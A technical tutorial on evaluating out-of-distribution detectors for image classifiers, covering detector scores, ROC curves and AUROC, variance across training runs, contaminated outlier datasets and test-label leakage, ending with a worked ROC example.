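# Evaluating out-of-distribution detectors: ROC curves, fixed false-alarm rates and confidence intervals over training runs

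## What an out-of-distribution detector does and what there is to measure

An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs to a machine-learning model that look unlike the model's training data. Ordinary classifiers need such a detector because they have no output for "none of these". A food-sorting line, for example, might use one to catch foreign material on the belt. Researchers have tested these detectors mostly on image classifiers, and sometimes on text and speech.

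CIFAR-10 is a standard research dataset of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, including dog, cat, automobile and ship. A classifier trained on it assigns one of these classes even to a picture that belongs to none of them, and it can do so with great confidence. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) ran a CIFAR-10 classifier on one CIFAR-10 photograph and one picture from SVHN, a dataset of street-view house numbers. The classifier gave its chosen class a probability of 1.0 for the photograph and 0.99 for the house number, so someone relying on the probability would have trusted both answers about equally.

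The arithmetic of the last layer explains much of this. A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_{j} e^{f_j}}$$

The softmax probabilities add up to one for any input, and the exponential turns modest differences between logits into large differences in probability. If one logit is five units higher than each of nine others, its class gets a probability of 94%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

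### Scores, thresholds and four outcomes

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same source as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, or outlier, comes from a different source. How different that source must be is partly a matter of choice. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, required only that it be "sufficiently different". Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, considered only cases where the true label of an OOD input lies outside the classifier's label set. In that narrower sense, an image of a house number is OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but a badly blurred image of a dog is not, because dog is one of the CIFAR-10 labels.

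The detector computes an OOD score $s(x)$ for each input $x$ and flags the input if the score exceeds a fixed outlier threshold $t$. Each input then has four possible outcomes.

| | Detector flags the input | Detector accepts the input |
|---|---|---|
| **OOD input** | hit | miss |
| **ID input** | false alarm | correct acceptance |

The detection rate, or true positive rate (TPR), is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, and the miss rate is one minus this. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate (FPR), is the share of ID inputs that it flags. Suppose a test has 1,000 ID inputs and 200 OOD inputs, and the detector flags 50 of the ID inputs and 120 of the OOD inputs. Its false-alarm rate is 5%, its detection rate is 60% and its miss rate is 40%.

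Accuracy would be a poor summary here, because a detector that never flags anything would be right on 83% of the inputs, compared with 89% for the detector in this example. Hendrycks and Gimpel avoided accuracy for this reason. Krumpl and colleagues also stress that the share of outliers a system will meet in use is unknown beforehand. Accuracy changes with that share, unlike the detection and false-alarm rates, which each describe only one row of the table.

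From here on, OOD is the positive class and a high score means OOD. Many papers do the reverse. Krumpl and colleagues accept an input when its score is high. Liu and colleagues negate their score so that ID inputs score higher, and a "false positive" in their paper is a house number accepted as a CIFAR-10 photograph, which the table above counts as a miss. Multiplying the scores by −1 and swapping the class names converts one convention to the other. This does not change some summary figures, but it changes the meaning of others, notably the widely used FPR95.

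### Five kinds of detector

All the detectors described here can run post hoc, meaning they use an already trained classifier without changing its weights. They differ in which of the classifier's numbers they use.

**Maximum softmax probability (MSP)**, the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed, treats a low probability for the predicted class as a sign of an outlier. The OOD score is therefore $-\max_c p_c$, which requires only the classifier's ordinary output.

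The **energy** and **maximum-logit** scores use the logits directly, without the softmax. The energy score of Liu and colleagues is $E(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{f_c}$ in its simplest form. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) recommended the maximum-logit score, $-\max_c f_c$, as a new baseline. With ten classes the two scores differ by at most $\log 10$, about 2.3, and they usually rank inputs in a similar order.

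The energy was −7.11 for the house number and −11.19 for the CIFAR-10 photograph, so it separated two inputs with nearly equal MSP scores. The logarithm of the top probability equals the largest logit plus the energy, so the largest logit was about 7.1 for the house number and 11.2 for the photograph. The softmax cancels that difference because it depends only on the gaps between logits. This pair of pictures illustrates the mechanism but proves nothing about averages.

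The remaining detectors use features, the numbers a network computes in the layers before its output. The last layer computes the logits from the feature vector in the penultimate layer.

**Mahalanobis distance** measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, computed the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class over the training images and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes together. For an input with features $z$ the score is

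$$s(x) = \min_c \,(z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c),$$

a squared distance in which directions of wide ordinary variation count for less. Their full version also perturbs the input slightly and combines several layers, with weights that, as *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) points out, come from a fit to OOD images as well as ID ones.

**Nearest neighbours (KNN)** drops the assumption that each class forms a Gaussian cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale the penultimate feature vector to length one and use its distance to the $k$-th closest training example as the score, with $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10. A statistical test of the features rejected the Gaussian assumption, which gave them some reason to distrust it.

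**GRAM** detects unusual combinations of features. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, measure how strongly each pair of channels in a layer responds together, and record the lowest and highest value of each measurement over the training images assigned to each class. A new input's score is the total distance by which its values fall outside the ranges for its predicted class, with each layer's contribution rescaled so that no layer dominates merely because of its size. For example, an image that the classifier labels "dog" gets a high score if its internal activations are unlike those of any dog in the training set.

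MSP, energy and maximum logit depend only on the classifier's outputs. Mahalanobis distance in its basic form and KNN depend on penultimate features, and GRAM depends on features from shallow layers to deep ones. Training constrains the outputs directly, because the labels provide their targets, but it constrains the features only indirectly, so the features can be arranged quite differently in two equally accurate networks.

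### Training runs and random seeds

A training run is one complete training of the model, from its initial weights to the finished network. Each run is partly random because the software sets the initial weights to random numbers and shuffles the training examples before each pass through them. Most recipes for training image models also crop, mirror or otherwise alter each picture at random.

A random seed is the number that starts the generator behind these draws. The same seed gives the same sequence of pseudo-random numbers, and so the same training run, but *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) adds that the rest of the computing environment must also stay the same. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, point to low-level routines on graphics processors whose results vary slightly between executions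 because the routines are designed for speed. The seed does not control this variation, and a user can only switch it off, which reduces speed by roughly 15%.

The spread between training runs does not divide neatly into a part due to the initial weights and a part due to the data order. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports an experiment on a language model with 300 million parameters, with five runs for each condition. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but varying either source alone clearly produced most of the spread. In *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of image generators, varying the initial weights alone reproduced 67% of the full standard deviation, and varying the data order alone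 reproduced 51%.

It is less clear how small a disturbance is enough to make training runs disagree. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, replicated a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit of the starting weights can produce the full amount of disagreement between runs, though the result depended on the length of training. *The FID Lottery* retrained a generator 24 times with everything seeded and attributed the spread between ordinary runs to the intended random draws rather than to numerical noise. The two results need not conflict, because the models and measurements differ. In either case, it is sensible for evaluators to let as many sources of chance as possible vary from run to run, as *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) recommends.

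### Ranking, threshold and repeatability

An evaluation of a detector can answer three separate questions, and published results often run them together.

One thing to measure is how well the score ranks inputs, whatever the threshold. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate over all thresholds. AUROC equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counting half, so an uninformative score gets 50%. A score can rank inputs well even when its values make no sense as probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier averaged 92% confidence on images of typeface characters, but MSP still separated those images from handwritten digits with an AUROC of 85%.

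Another is how well the detector works at one particular threshold, since a system in use has to have one. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, warn that a small change in the threshold can sometimes greatly alter a detector's quality. A detector that ranks images better overall can also do worse at a given threshold. On a CIFAR-10 classifier tested with SVHN house numbers, Liu and colleagues found an AUROC of 91.9% for MSP and 91.0% for energy. But at the threshold where 5% of the CIFAR-10 images raised a false alarm, MSP missed 48% of the house numbers and energy missed 36%. On this evidence, someone choosing a detector for a system that can tolerate 5% false alarms should prefer energy, despite its slightly lower AUROC.

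How far either result would hold if someone repeated the work depends heavily on whether they used a new sample of test inputs or a new training run. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) tried both in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*. They drew 10,000 OOD test images at random from a larger pool, 100 times over, and the AUROC of each detector moved by about one percentage point. Then they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier ten times with different seeds. With house numbers as the OOD images, the AUROC of KNN ranged over 50 points, while the classifier's accuracy hardly changed. The AUROC of MSP on the same ten networks ranged over about 3 points.

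For ordinary accuracy, the balance is nearly the opposite. Jordan ran one CIFAR-10 training recipe 60,000 times. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points between runs, but Jordan estimated that this would fall to about 0.03 with an unlimited supply of similar test images. Most of the spread therefore came from the particular images in the test set. Runs differed more on data unlike the training set. For 1,000 ImageNet classifiers, the estimated standard deviation was 0.03 points on the ordinary validation images and 0.26 on a shifted set called ImageNet-Sketch. Jordan measured accuracy, not detection, and left the cause open. But OOD detectors have to work on unfamiliar data, so stable accuracy on ordinary test images is not evidence of a stable detector.

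A detector's measured performance also varies with the choice of outliers. *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) held out different groups of digit classes as OOD and trained with 100 seeds for each of five such splits. The AUROC of a softmax-based detector varied considerably within each split and also between splits.

The kind of repetition that matters depends on the claim. A company about to deploy a trained network needs to know how that network will perform on new inputs, and variation between training runs doesn't matter until it retrains. A researcher who says that KNN beats MSP is making a claim about a procedure, and one training run provides only one observation of that procedure, however many test images are used.

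## Choosing the test inputs and keeping the data splits apart

The false-alarm rate depends on which ID inputs an evaluator tests, and the detection rate depends on which outliers. Both choices therefore come before any curve or threshold. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside ID test inputs that the model has never seen and that vary as much as the inputs it will meet in use.
2. Choose several OOD test sets, from inputs that resemble the training classes to inputs that look nothing like them.
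3. Inspect the OOD images and remove any that show an object from a training class.
4. Use separate data for training the model, tuning the detector, setting the threshold and computing the final results.

### The ID test set

The ID test set is normally a random part of the original dataset that the developers kept out of training. It may be too clean, because a camera in use also produces blurred or badly lit pictures of familiar objects, which a detector can mistake for outliers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a public benchmark for OOD detectors, tested the effect of including more varied ID images on ImageNet-1K, a dataset with 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They expanded the ordinary ID test set with corrupted images, pictures in other styles and a fresh sample of photographs, all showing the same classes. The AUROC of MSP on outliers similar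 to the training classes fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most detectors lost more than ten points.

An evaluator has to decide what the detector is for before labelling the test data, because that aim determines whether flagging a blurred dog is a mistake. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, distinguish new-class detection, which looks for objects outside the classifier's label set, from failure detection, which also covers familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions. The ImageNet classifier was right on only 54% of the enlarged ID set, compared with 76% of the ordinary one, so some of the extra false alarms would have stopped a wrong answer, although they still count as false alarms for new-class detection.

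### Near and far outliers

Near-OOD inputs resemble the training classes and far-OOD inputs do not. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a photograph of a bottle is near, because it shows a single object much as the training images do, and a handwritten digit is far. OpenOOD v1.5 uses these test sets:

| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
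| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

MNIST contains handwritten digits, Places365 contains scenes and iNaturalist contains photographs of wild species. SSB-hard and NINCO contain photographs chosen to be outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes but hard to distinguish from them. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet that takes less compute to train on.

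A simpler way to get near outliers is to leave one or more classes out of training and test on those, as the textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests. The images then come from a single source, so a detector cannot succeed just by picking up differences in camera or file format. But splitting a ten-class dataset leaves few classes on either side, which Zhang and colleagues consider unrepresentative of real use. They prefer pairs like CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have different classes but come from the same larger collection. They also exclude two popular sets of resized images, LSUN-R and TIN-R, because visible artefacts make those images trivial to detect. *DAVIS* (2026), which proposes a new detector, still includes the resized LSUN images among its far-OOD sets.

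With 1,000 varied classes it is hard to say which objects are semantically close to ImageNet, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its OOD sets by how well existing detectors did on them. For ImageNet, then, near-OOD sets are harder by construction. The CIFAR groups rest on image content, and there the expected order does not always hold. These are the AUROCs, in per cent, that Zhang and colleagues report for the detectors introduced above:

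| Detector | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 80.9 | 79.8 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 81.1 | 79.7 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 58.7 | 69.4 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| KNN | 90.6 | 93.0 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
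| GRAM | 58.7 | 71.7 | 51.7 | 73.4 | 61.7 | 79.7 |

On CIFAR-100, all three scores that use only the classifier's outputs did slightly better on near outliers than on far ones, so outliers that look stranger to people are not always easier to detect.

Images with almost no content belong in an evaluation, even though they look too easy to bother with, because a covered lens or a broken camera can easily produce one and a detector can miss it. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) built 17 sets of simple synthetic images, including plain black, white and grey ones. They count a detector as failing a set if it misses more than 10% of the images at a threshold where 5% of ID images raise a false alarm. With a ConvNeXt network, a modern image classifier, the Mahalanobis detector missed every black, white and grey image. It failed more than one set on at least 21 of the 26 networks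 tested.

Other fields need their own near-OOD and far-OOD test sets, and may also need new detector settings. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) added a third group, extreme-OOD, and searched for new settings on each benchmark because most methods were tuned on CIFAR and ImageNet.

### Known objects among the supposed outliers

An image from an OOD dataset may still show an object from a class the classifier was trained on. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of twelve OOD datasets used with ImageNet-1K. Of the images they could judge, 59.5% contained an ImageNet-1K object in Places and 57.0% did in Species, a set of wildlife photographs. The share was 41.6% in SSB-hard and 25.6% in Textures, but only 4.9% in OpenImage-O and 2.5% in a set of iNaturalist plants.

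Some of these errors come from similar class names, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Others come from objects that happen to be in the picture. For example, a photograph of a flying fox may have oranges in the background, and "orange" is an ImageNet class. Comparing lists of labels would reveal the first kind of error but not the second.

Errors of this kind hurt good detectors most. In the flying fox picture, a strong classifier confidently recognised the oranges, so MSP accepted the image and the evaluation counted a miss. A weaker classifier failed to recognise the oranges, predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and got credit for a detection. The contamination had also hidden part of Mahalanobis's advantage over MSP. After Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Species, the miss rate at 5% false alarms fell by 25.6 points for MSP and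 33.2 points for Mahalanobis. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points.

A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose a share $p$ of the supposed outliers are really ID, and a perfect detector scores every true outlier above every ID input. It treats the mislabelled images like any other ID images, so each of them outscores a random ID input half the time. The measured AUROC is then

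$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 1-\tfrac{p}{2},$$

and at a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ the measured miss rate is $p(1-\alpha)$. With the 57% contamination in Species, a perfect detector would get an AUROC of 71.5% and would appear to miss 54% of outliers at 5% false alarms. With the 41.6% in SSB-hard its AUROC would be 79.2%. OpenOOD v1.5 still uses a version of SSB-hard as one of its two near-OOD sets for ImageNet, so faulty labels probably explain part of the low scores in that column.

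Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) to avoid the problem. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they checked every image themselves. They displayed a classifier's top five predictions beside each image to help them remember the 1,000 class names. They dropped any image that showed even part of an ID object, and any they could not decide about. They also rejected classes that an ImageNet label covers under one reading but not another. For example, they excluded the Sumatran orangutan because the ImageNet class is called "orangutan", although the scientific name for that class refers only to the Bornean species. They argue that software cannot replace this inspection, because a program that could filter difficult outliers would already solve the detection problem.

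The ID images need checking as well. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) found that 655 images in ImageNet's validation set, or 1.3%, show none of the 1,000 classes. Evaluators who use the whole set as ID data count a correct flag on any of these images as a false alarm. This error matters little at a false-alarm rate of 20% but a good deal at 2%.

### Training, tuning, calibration and test data

Many detectors have settings to choose, such as the number of neighbours in KNN. If an evaluator tries several values on the test data and reports the best, the result is too optimistic. Zhang and colleagues found that several earlier papers, including the one that introduced the Mahalanobis detector, had tuned on test outliers. OpenOOD v1.5 sets aside tuning data instead. For CIFAR-10 the division is as follows:

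| Purpose | Data in OpenOOD v1.5 |
|---|---|
| Training the classifier | 50,000 CIFAR-10 images |
| Tuning the detector | 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes |
| Setting the threshold (calibration) | no separate set |
| Final results | 9,000 other CIFAR-10 images and the six OOD test sets |

For ImageNet-1K, tuning uses 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O. The software picks the settings that give the best AUROC on these images and applies them unchanged to the test data. OOD classes used for tuning, or for training methods that learn from example outliers, must not appear among the test outliers. The first version of OpenOOD broke this rule for training, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. Zhang and colleagues also removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlapped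 with the CIFAR classes.

The OpenOOD protocol uses three training runs for each method, up from one in the first version, and reports the mean and standard deviation. ImageNet-1K is the exception, because training on it takes a lot of compute and most of the results come from a single published network. Papers such as *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still follow the protocol.

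The benchmark has two gaps for someone who wants to deploy a detector. First, it has no calibration set because AUROC needs no threshold. A deployer must hold out more ID inputs to set one, and how many depends on how precisely they need to control false alarms. Second, the tuning outliers come from Tiny ImageNet or OpenImage-O, each of which also supplies a test set. The images and classes differ, but settings tuned on one part of a collection may work better on the rest of it than on images from other sources. *DAVIS* avoids this second problem by tuning without any outliers.

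Test labels can also leak into a result less obviously, through the choice of checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. In *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, Lu and Yan (2026) studied detectors of anomalous graphs, which classify whole networks of nodes and links, such as molecules. These detectors train only on normal graphs, yet the code of a widely used benchmark, UB-GOLD, measured AUROC on the test set throughout training and kept the checkpoint with the highest value. Lu and Yan audited 14 other code bases and found that eight used test labels to choose checkpoints or settings.

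The checkpoint with the highest test AUROC scored 5.32 points above the last checkpoint of the same run, averaged over 12 detectors, eight datasets and three seeds. Lu and Yan then took the best epoch (the number of passes through the training data) under one seed and evaluated the checkpoint from that epoch under another. The gain over the last checkpoint fell to 2.55 points (95% interval 1.16 to 4.02). So roughly half the gain came from stopping at a better time, and the rest was specific to the run. A user without labelled anomalies could not get even the 2.55 points, because finding the right epoch required test labels.

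The rest of the gain comes from picking the highest of many noisy measurements, which is usually too high. If 50 checkpoints were equally good and their measured AUROCs had independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would look about 4.5 points better than it was. Real checkpoints from one run are not independent, but Lu and Yan saw the same effect when they shuffled the test labels and choosing the "best" checkpoint still produced a gain of up to 3.80 points. In a separate check, they chose the checkpoint on half of the test graphs and measured it on the other half, and a little under half of the gain remained.

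Mixing up the splits can also make a detector look worse. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested a detector on scanned documents with memos as the outliers and got an AUROC of 32.6%, far below chance. The detector correctly scored the memos as familiar, because both the model's training data and the detector's reference data contained memos. After Balachandran removed memos from training and retrained, the AUROC rose to 91.1%, and KNN's AUROC rose from 63.4% to 92.4%.

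Balachandran proposes a check that needs no retraining. The evaluator fits a simple linear classifier, with labels, to separate the ID inputs from the supposed outliers. If the classifier separates them almost perfectly while no ordinary detector gets above 65%, the supposed outliers may come from a class the model has already learned. This check caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. Among 24 standard pairs of datasets, it flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which Balachandran attributes to real difficulty and not to a leak.

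### Rankings that change with the datasets

Even with clean data and separate splits, the winning detector depends on the test sets. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) showed this early on in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, using 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets and one standard training procedure. They compared MSP, Mahalanobis, a distance-based method of their own and ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the input before computing MSP. No method beat any other on all 16 pairs. Mahalanobis came closest, beating MSP on 14 and ODIN on 12. When they trained on a tenth of the data, Mahalanobis beat ODIN on only 3 pairs, probably because estimating a covariance matrix takes many examples.

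Two artificial two-dimensional datasets showed why. In one, the outliers were far from both the training points and the boundary between the two classes. A classifier is most confident far from its boundary, so MSP got an AUROC of 0%, while a distance-based score got 100%. In the other, the outliers were close to the boundary, near a few stray training points. MSP got 100%, and the distance-based score got 32.5%. Neither score is better in general, because each suits a different arrangement of the data.

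Zhang and colleagues also found no overall winner in their much larger comparison of about 40 methods. KNN had the best near-OOD score on CIFAR-10 in the table above, but on ImageNet-1K it scored about five points below MSP. Results on small images are therefore weak evidence of how a method will perform on large ones.

When the outliers are held-out classes, chance also affects which method looks best. There are about $5\times10^{290}$ ways to choose 600 known classes from ImageNet's 1,000, and published evaluations usually average over three to five random splits. To test whether five are enough, *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* ran five methods 1,000 times on each of several datasets, with a new split and seed each time. It then simulated a typical paper 10,000 times, each time drawing five results per method and picking the method with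 the highest average. Three of the methods each had a substantial chance of winning, so luck largely determined which of them a typical paper would call best.

The proposed remedy is Monte Carlo sampling, which means estimating an average from many random draws. If $A(r_i)$ is a detector's AUROC with random split and seed $r_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A(r_i).$$

This is the usual practice when $N=5$, but here $N$ grows until the estimate is precise enough for the claim. Five or fewer draws were enough to show a statistically significant difference between two methods in only six comparisons, and in some cases 1,000 were not enough. An evaluator should still set the required precision beforehand, because testing after every draw and stopping at the first significant result would produce too many chance findings.

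Using more splits does not make up for testing on a narrow range of outliers. In the same experiments, classifiers trained on some of the CIFAR-100 classes detected house numbers better than they detected the held-out classes, but tended to do worse on random noise, so held-out classes are not a worst case.

### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

Some researchers doubt that better test data can fix this kind of detector. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier learns only what separates its training classes. They say feature-based scores measure how unusual an input's features are and output-based scores measure how uncertain the predicted label is, but neither tests whether the input comes from a different distribution.

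In one experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was tested on dogs. Nothing in training had required it to tell dogs from cats, their features overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%. For ImageNet networks, a linear classifier was trained on labelled ID and OOD features to estimate how much information the features hold for separating the two. Even this classifier, which had seen examples of the outliers, could not fully separate the harder sets. The Mahalanobis detector was also poor at using the information that the features did hold. Keeping only the feature directions most useful for a given OOD set raised its AUROC on that set by more than ten points on average, but the best directions for one set made detection worse on others.

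Output-based scores can fail on both ID and OOD images. A classifier may reasonably be unsure about an ImageNet photograph that shows several objects, even though the photograph is ID. It is also about as confident on striped textures, which are OOD, as it is on ID images.

Estimating how common an input is among the training data, without a classifier, does not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number. ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and outliers one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Scoring inputs with a perfect model of the ID data means treating values far from 0 in either direction as suspicious, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Ranking inputs from lowest to highest, with the highest most suspicious, gives 92.1%. This is the best possible result because the outliers are all shifted upwards, but choosing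 that ranking requires knowing where the outliers lie.

Later work supports much of this. Balachandran found the same gap in 19 clean tests. A classifier with access to labelled outliers reached AUROCs of 87% to 100%, and no ordinary detector came close to matching it. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict material properties, found both kinds of failure. On two of its five tasks, a classifier trained with labelled outliers beat the average detector by about 8 points, and on the other three even that classifier did no better than chance. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) reports that in fetal ultrasound the classifier built for the medical task was not always the best basis for a detector, as one would expect if features depend on what the training labels required.

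Li and colleagues call the errors of their linear classifier "irreducible", which is too strong. A linear classifier on the last layer of features sets no limit for a detector that separates inputs along a curved boundary or uses earlier layers, as GRAM does. Richer features can also help a great deal. On the outliers in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, no combination of network and detector had an FPR95 below 51% (lower is better, and guessing gives 95%). But a model trained on images and text reached 6.0% when it was given the names of the outlier classes as alternatives. This rebuts the claim that the features lack the necessary information, but it supports the claim that someone has to say what the outliers are.

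That requirement applies beyond classifiers. The probability that an input is OOD depends on what the outliers look like and how common they are, and no amount of ID data reveals either. Li and colleagues recommend estimating this probability directly, which still requires assuming something about the outliers. Probably no method can produce an all-purpose detector, but a method can produce one for a specified range of outliers, and the evaluator can measure how well it works on them.

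Some users only need to know when the model's answer is likely to be wrong, not to find every input from a different distribution. For them, it helps that detectors in *MOOD* separated the outliers better where the model's prediction errors grew more. This is a weaker defence of detectors that miss new classes in image classification. A classifier trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gives every dog a wrong label, and the Mahalanobis detector missed those dogs.

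### Scores and unknown future inputs

If the ID inputs keep coming from the same source, a random sample of them gives a sound estimate of the future false-alarm rate, but there is no comparable sample of future outliers for estimating the detection rate. Bitterwolf and colleagues admit that they could not choose NINCO's classes at random, since nobody can sample randomly from everything that might appear in front of a camera. A confidence interval for the detection rate can account for the number of images and training runs, but not for kinds of outlier missing from the test set.

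Averages hide how much those kinds matter. The best detector on NINCO, Mahalanobis on a pretrained vision transformer, missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals at a 5% false-alarm rate, mostly because the classifier classified them as sea lions. It missed 84% of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the result for every OOD class, so that readers can look up the ones they care about. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) similarly lists its results for each pair of ID and OOD datasets without averaging.

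A detector may also score well because the test outliers differ from the normal data in a way that future outliers will not. In the graph study by Lu and Yan, scoring graphs only by their size and density gave an AUROC of 98.7% on one dataset. Lu and Yan also tested eight detectors on six kinds of structural change that kept graph size fixed. The AUROC was 60% or less in 81% of the combinations, although simple counts of small substructures detected every kind of change with an AUROC of at least 86%.

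For a deployed system, the most informative outliers are those it could plausibly receive. The operator of a food-sorting line can photograph the plastic, stones and metal that have turned up on the belt, add blank and badly lit frames, and report a detection rate for each type. A second test can confirm or refute a result such as "90% of plastic fragments at 1% false alarms", but it can do the same for "90% of foreign objects" only if the operator also lists the objects.

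## Drawing the ROC curve and computing the area under it

A result such as "90% of plastic fragments at 1% false alarms" describes a detector at one threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The name comes from radar engineers, who developed the curve during the Second World War to judge how well their receivers detected enemy objects.

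### Drawing the curve by hand

The algorithm needs only each test input's score and its true label, ID or OOD.

1. Sort all the inputs together, from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Start in the bottom left corner of the plot. The threshold is above every score, so the detector flags nothing.
3. Lower the threshold past one score at a time. For an OOD input, step up by one divided by the number of OOD inputs. For an ID input, step right by one divided by the number of ID inputs.
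4. Stop in the top right corner, where the detector flags everything.

Suppose five ID inputs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and four OOD inputs score 0.35, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The curve then moves up 25 percentage points for each OOD input and right 20 points for each ID input.

| Score the threshold passes | Input | Step | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | | 0% | 0% |
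| 0.9 | OOD | up | 0% | 25% |
| 0.8 | OOD | up | 0% | 50% |
| 0.7 | ID | right | 20% | 50% |
| 0.6 | OOD | up | 20% | 75% |
| 0.4 | ID | right | 40% | 75% |
| 0.35 | OOD | up | 40% | 100% |
| 0.3 | ID | right | 60% | 100% |
| 0.2 | ID | right | 80% | 100% |
| 0.1 | ID | right | 100% | 100% |

Each step to the right adds a vertical strip to the area under the curve. The five strips are each 0.2 wide, with heights of 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1, so the AUROC is 0.2 × 4.25 = 0.85.

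Counting pairs gives the same number. There are 5 × 4 = 20 ways to pair an ID input with an OOD input. The OOD input with a score of 0.35 is above three ID inputs, the one at 0.6 is above four, and the ones at 0.8 and 0.9 are above all five. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, a fraction of 0.85.

The methods agree because the height of a strip is the share of OOD inputs that outscore the ID input in question. When the threshold passes the ID input at 0.7, it has already passed two of the four OOD inputs, so that strip is 2/4 high and 1/5 wide and contributes 2/20. The other strips contribute 3/20, 4/20, 4/20 and 4/20. In general, with $n$ ID scores $s_i$ and $m$ OOD scores $s'_j$,

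$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\mathbf{1}[s'_j > s_i] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s'_j = s_i]\right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Software normally sorts instead of comparing pairs, because 9,000 ID and 9,000 OOD inputs make 81 million pairs but only 18,000 scores to sort.

### Ties and reversed signs

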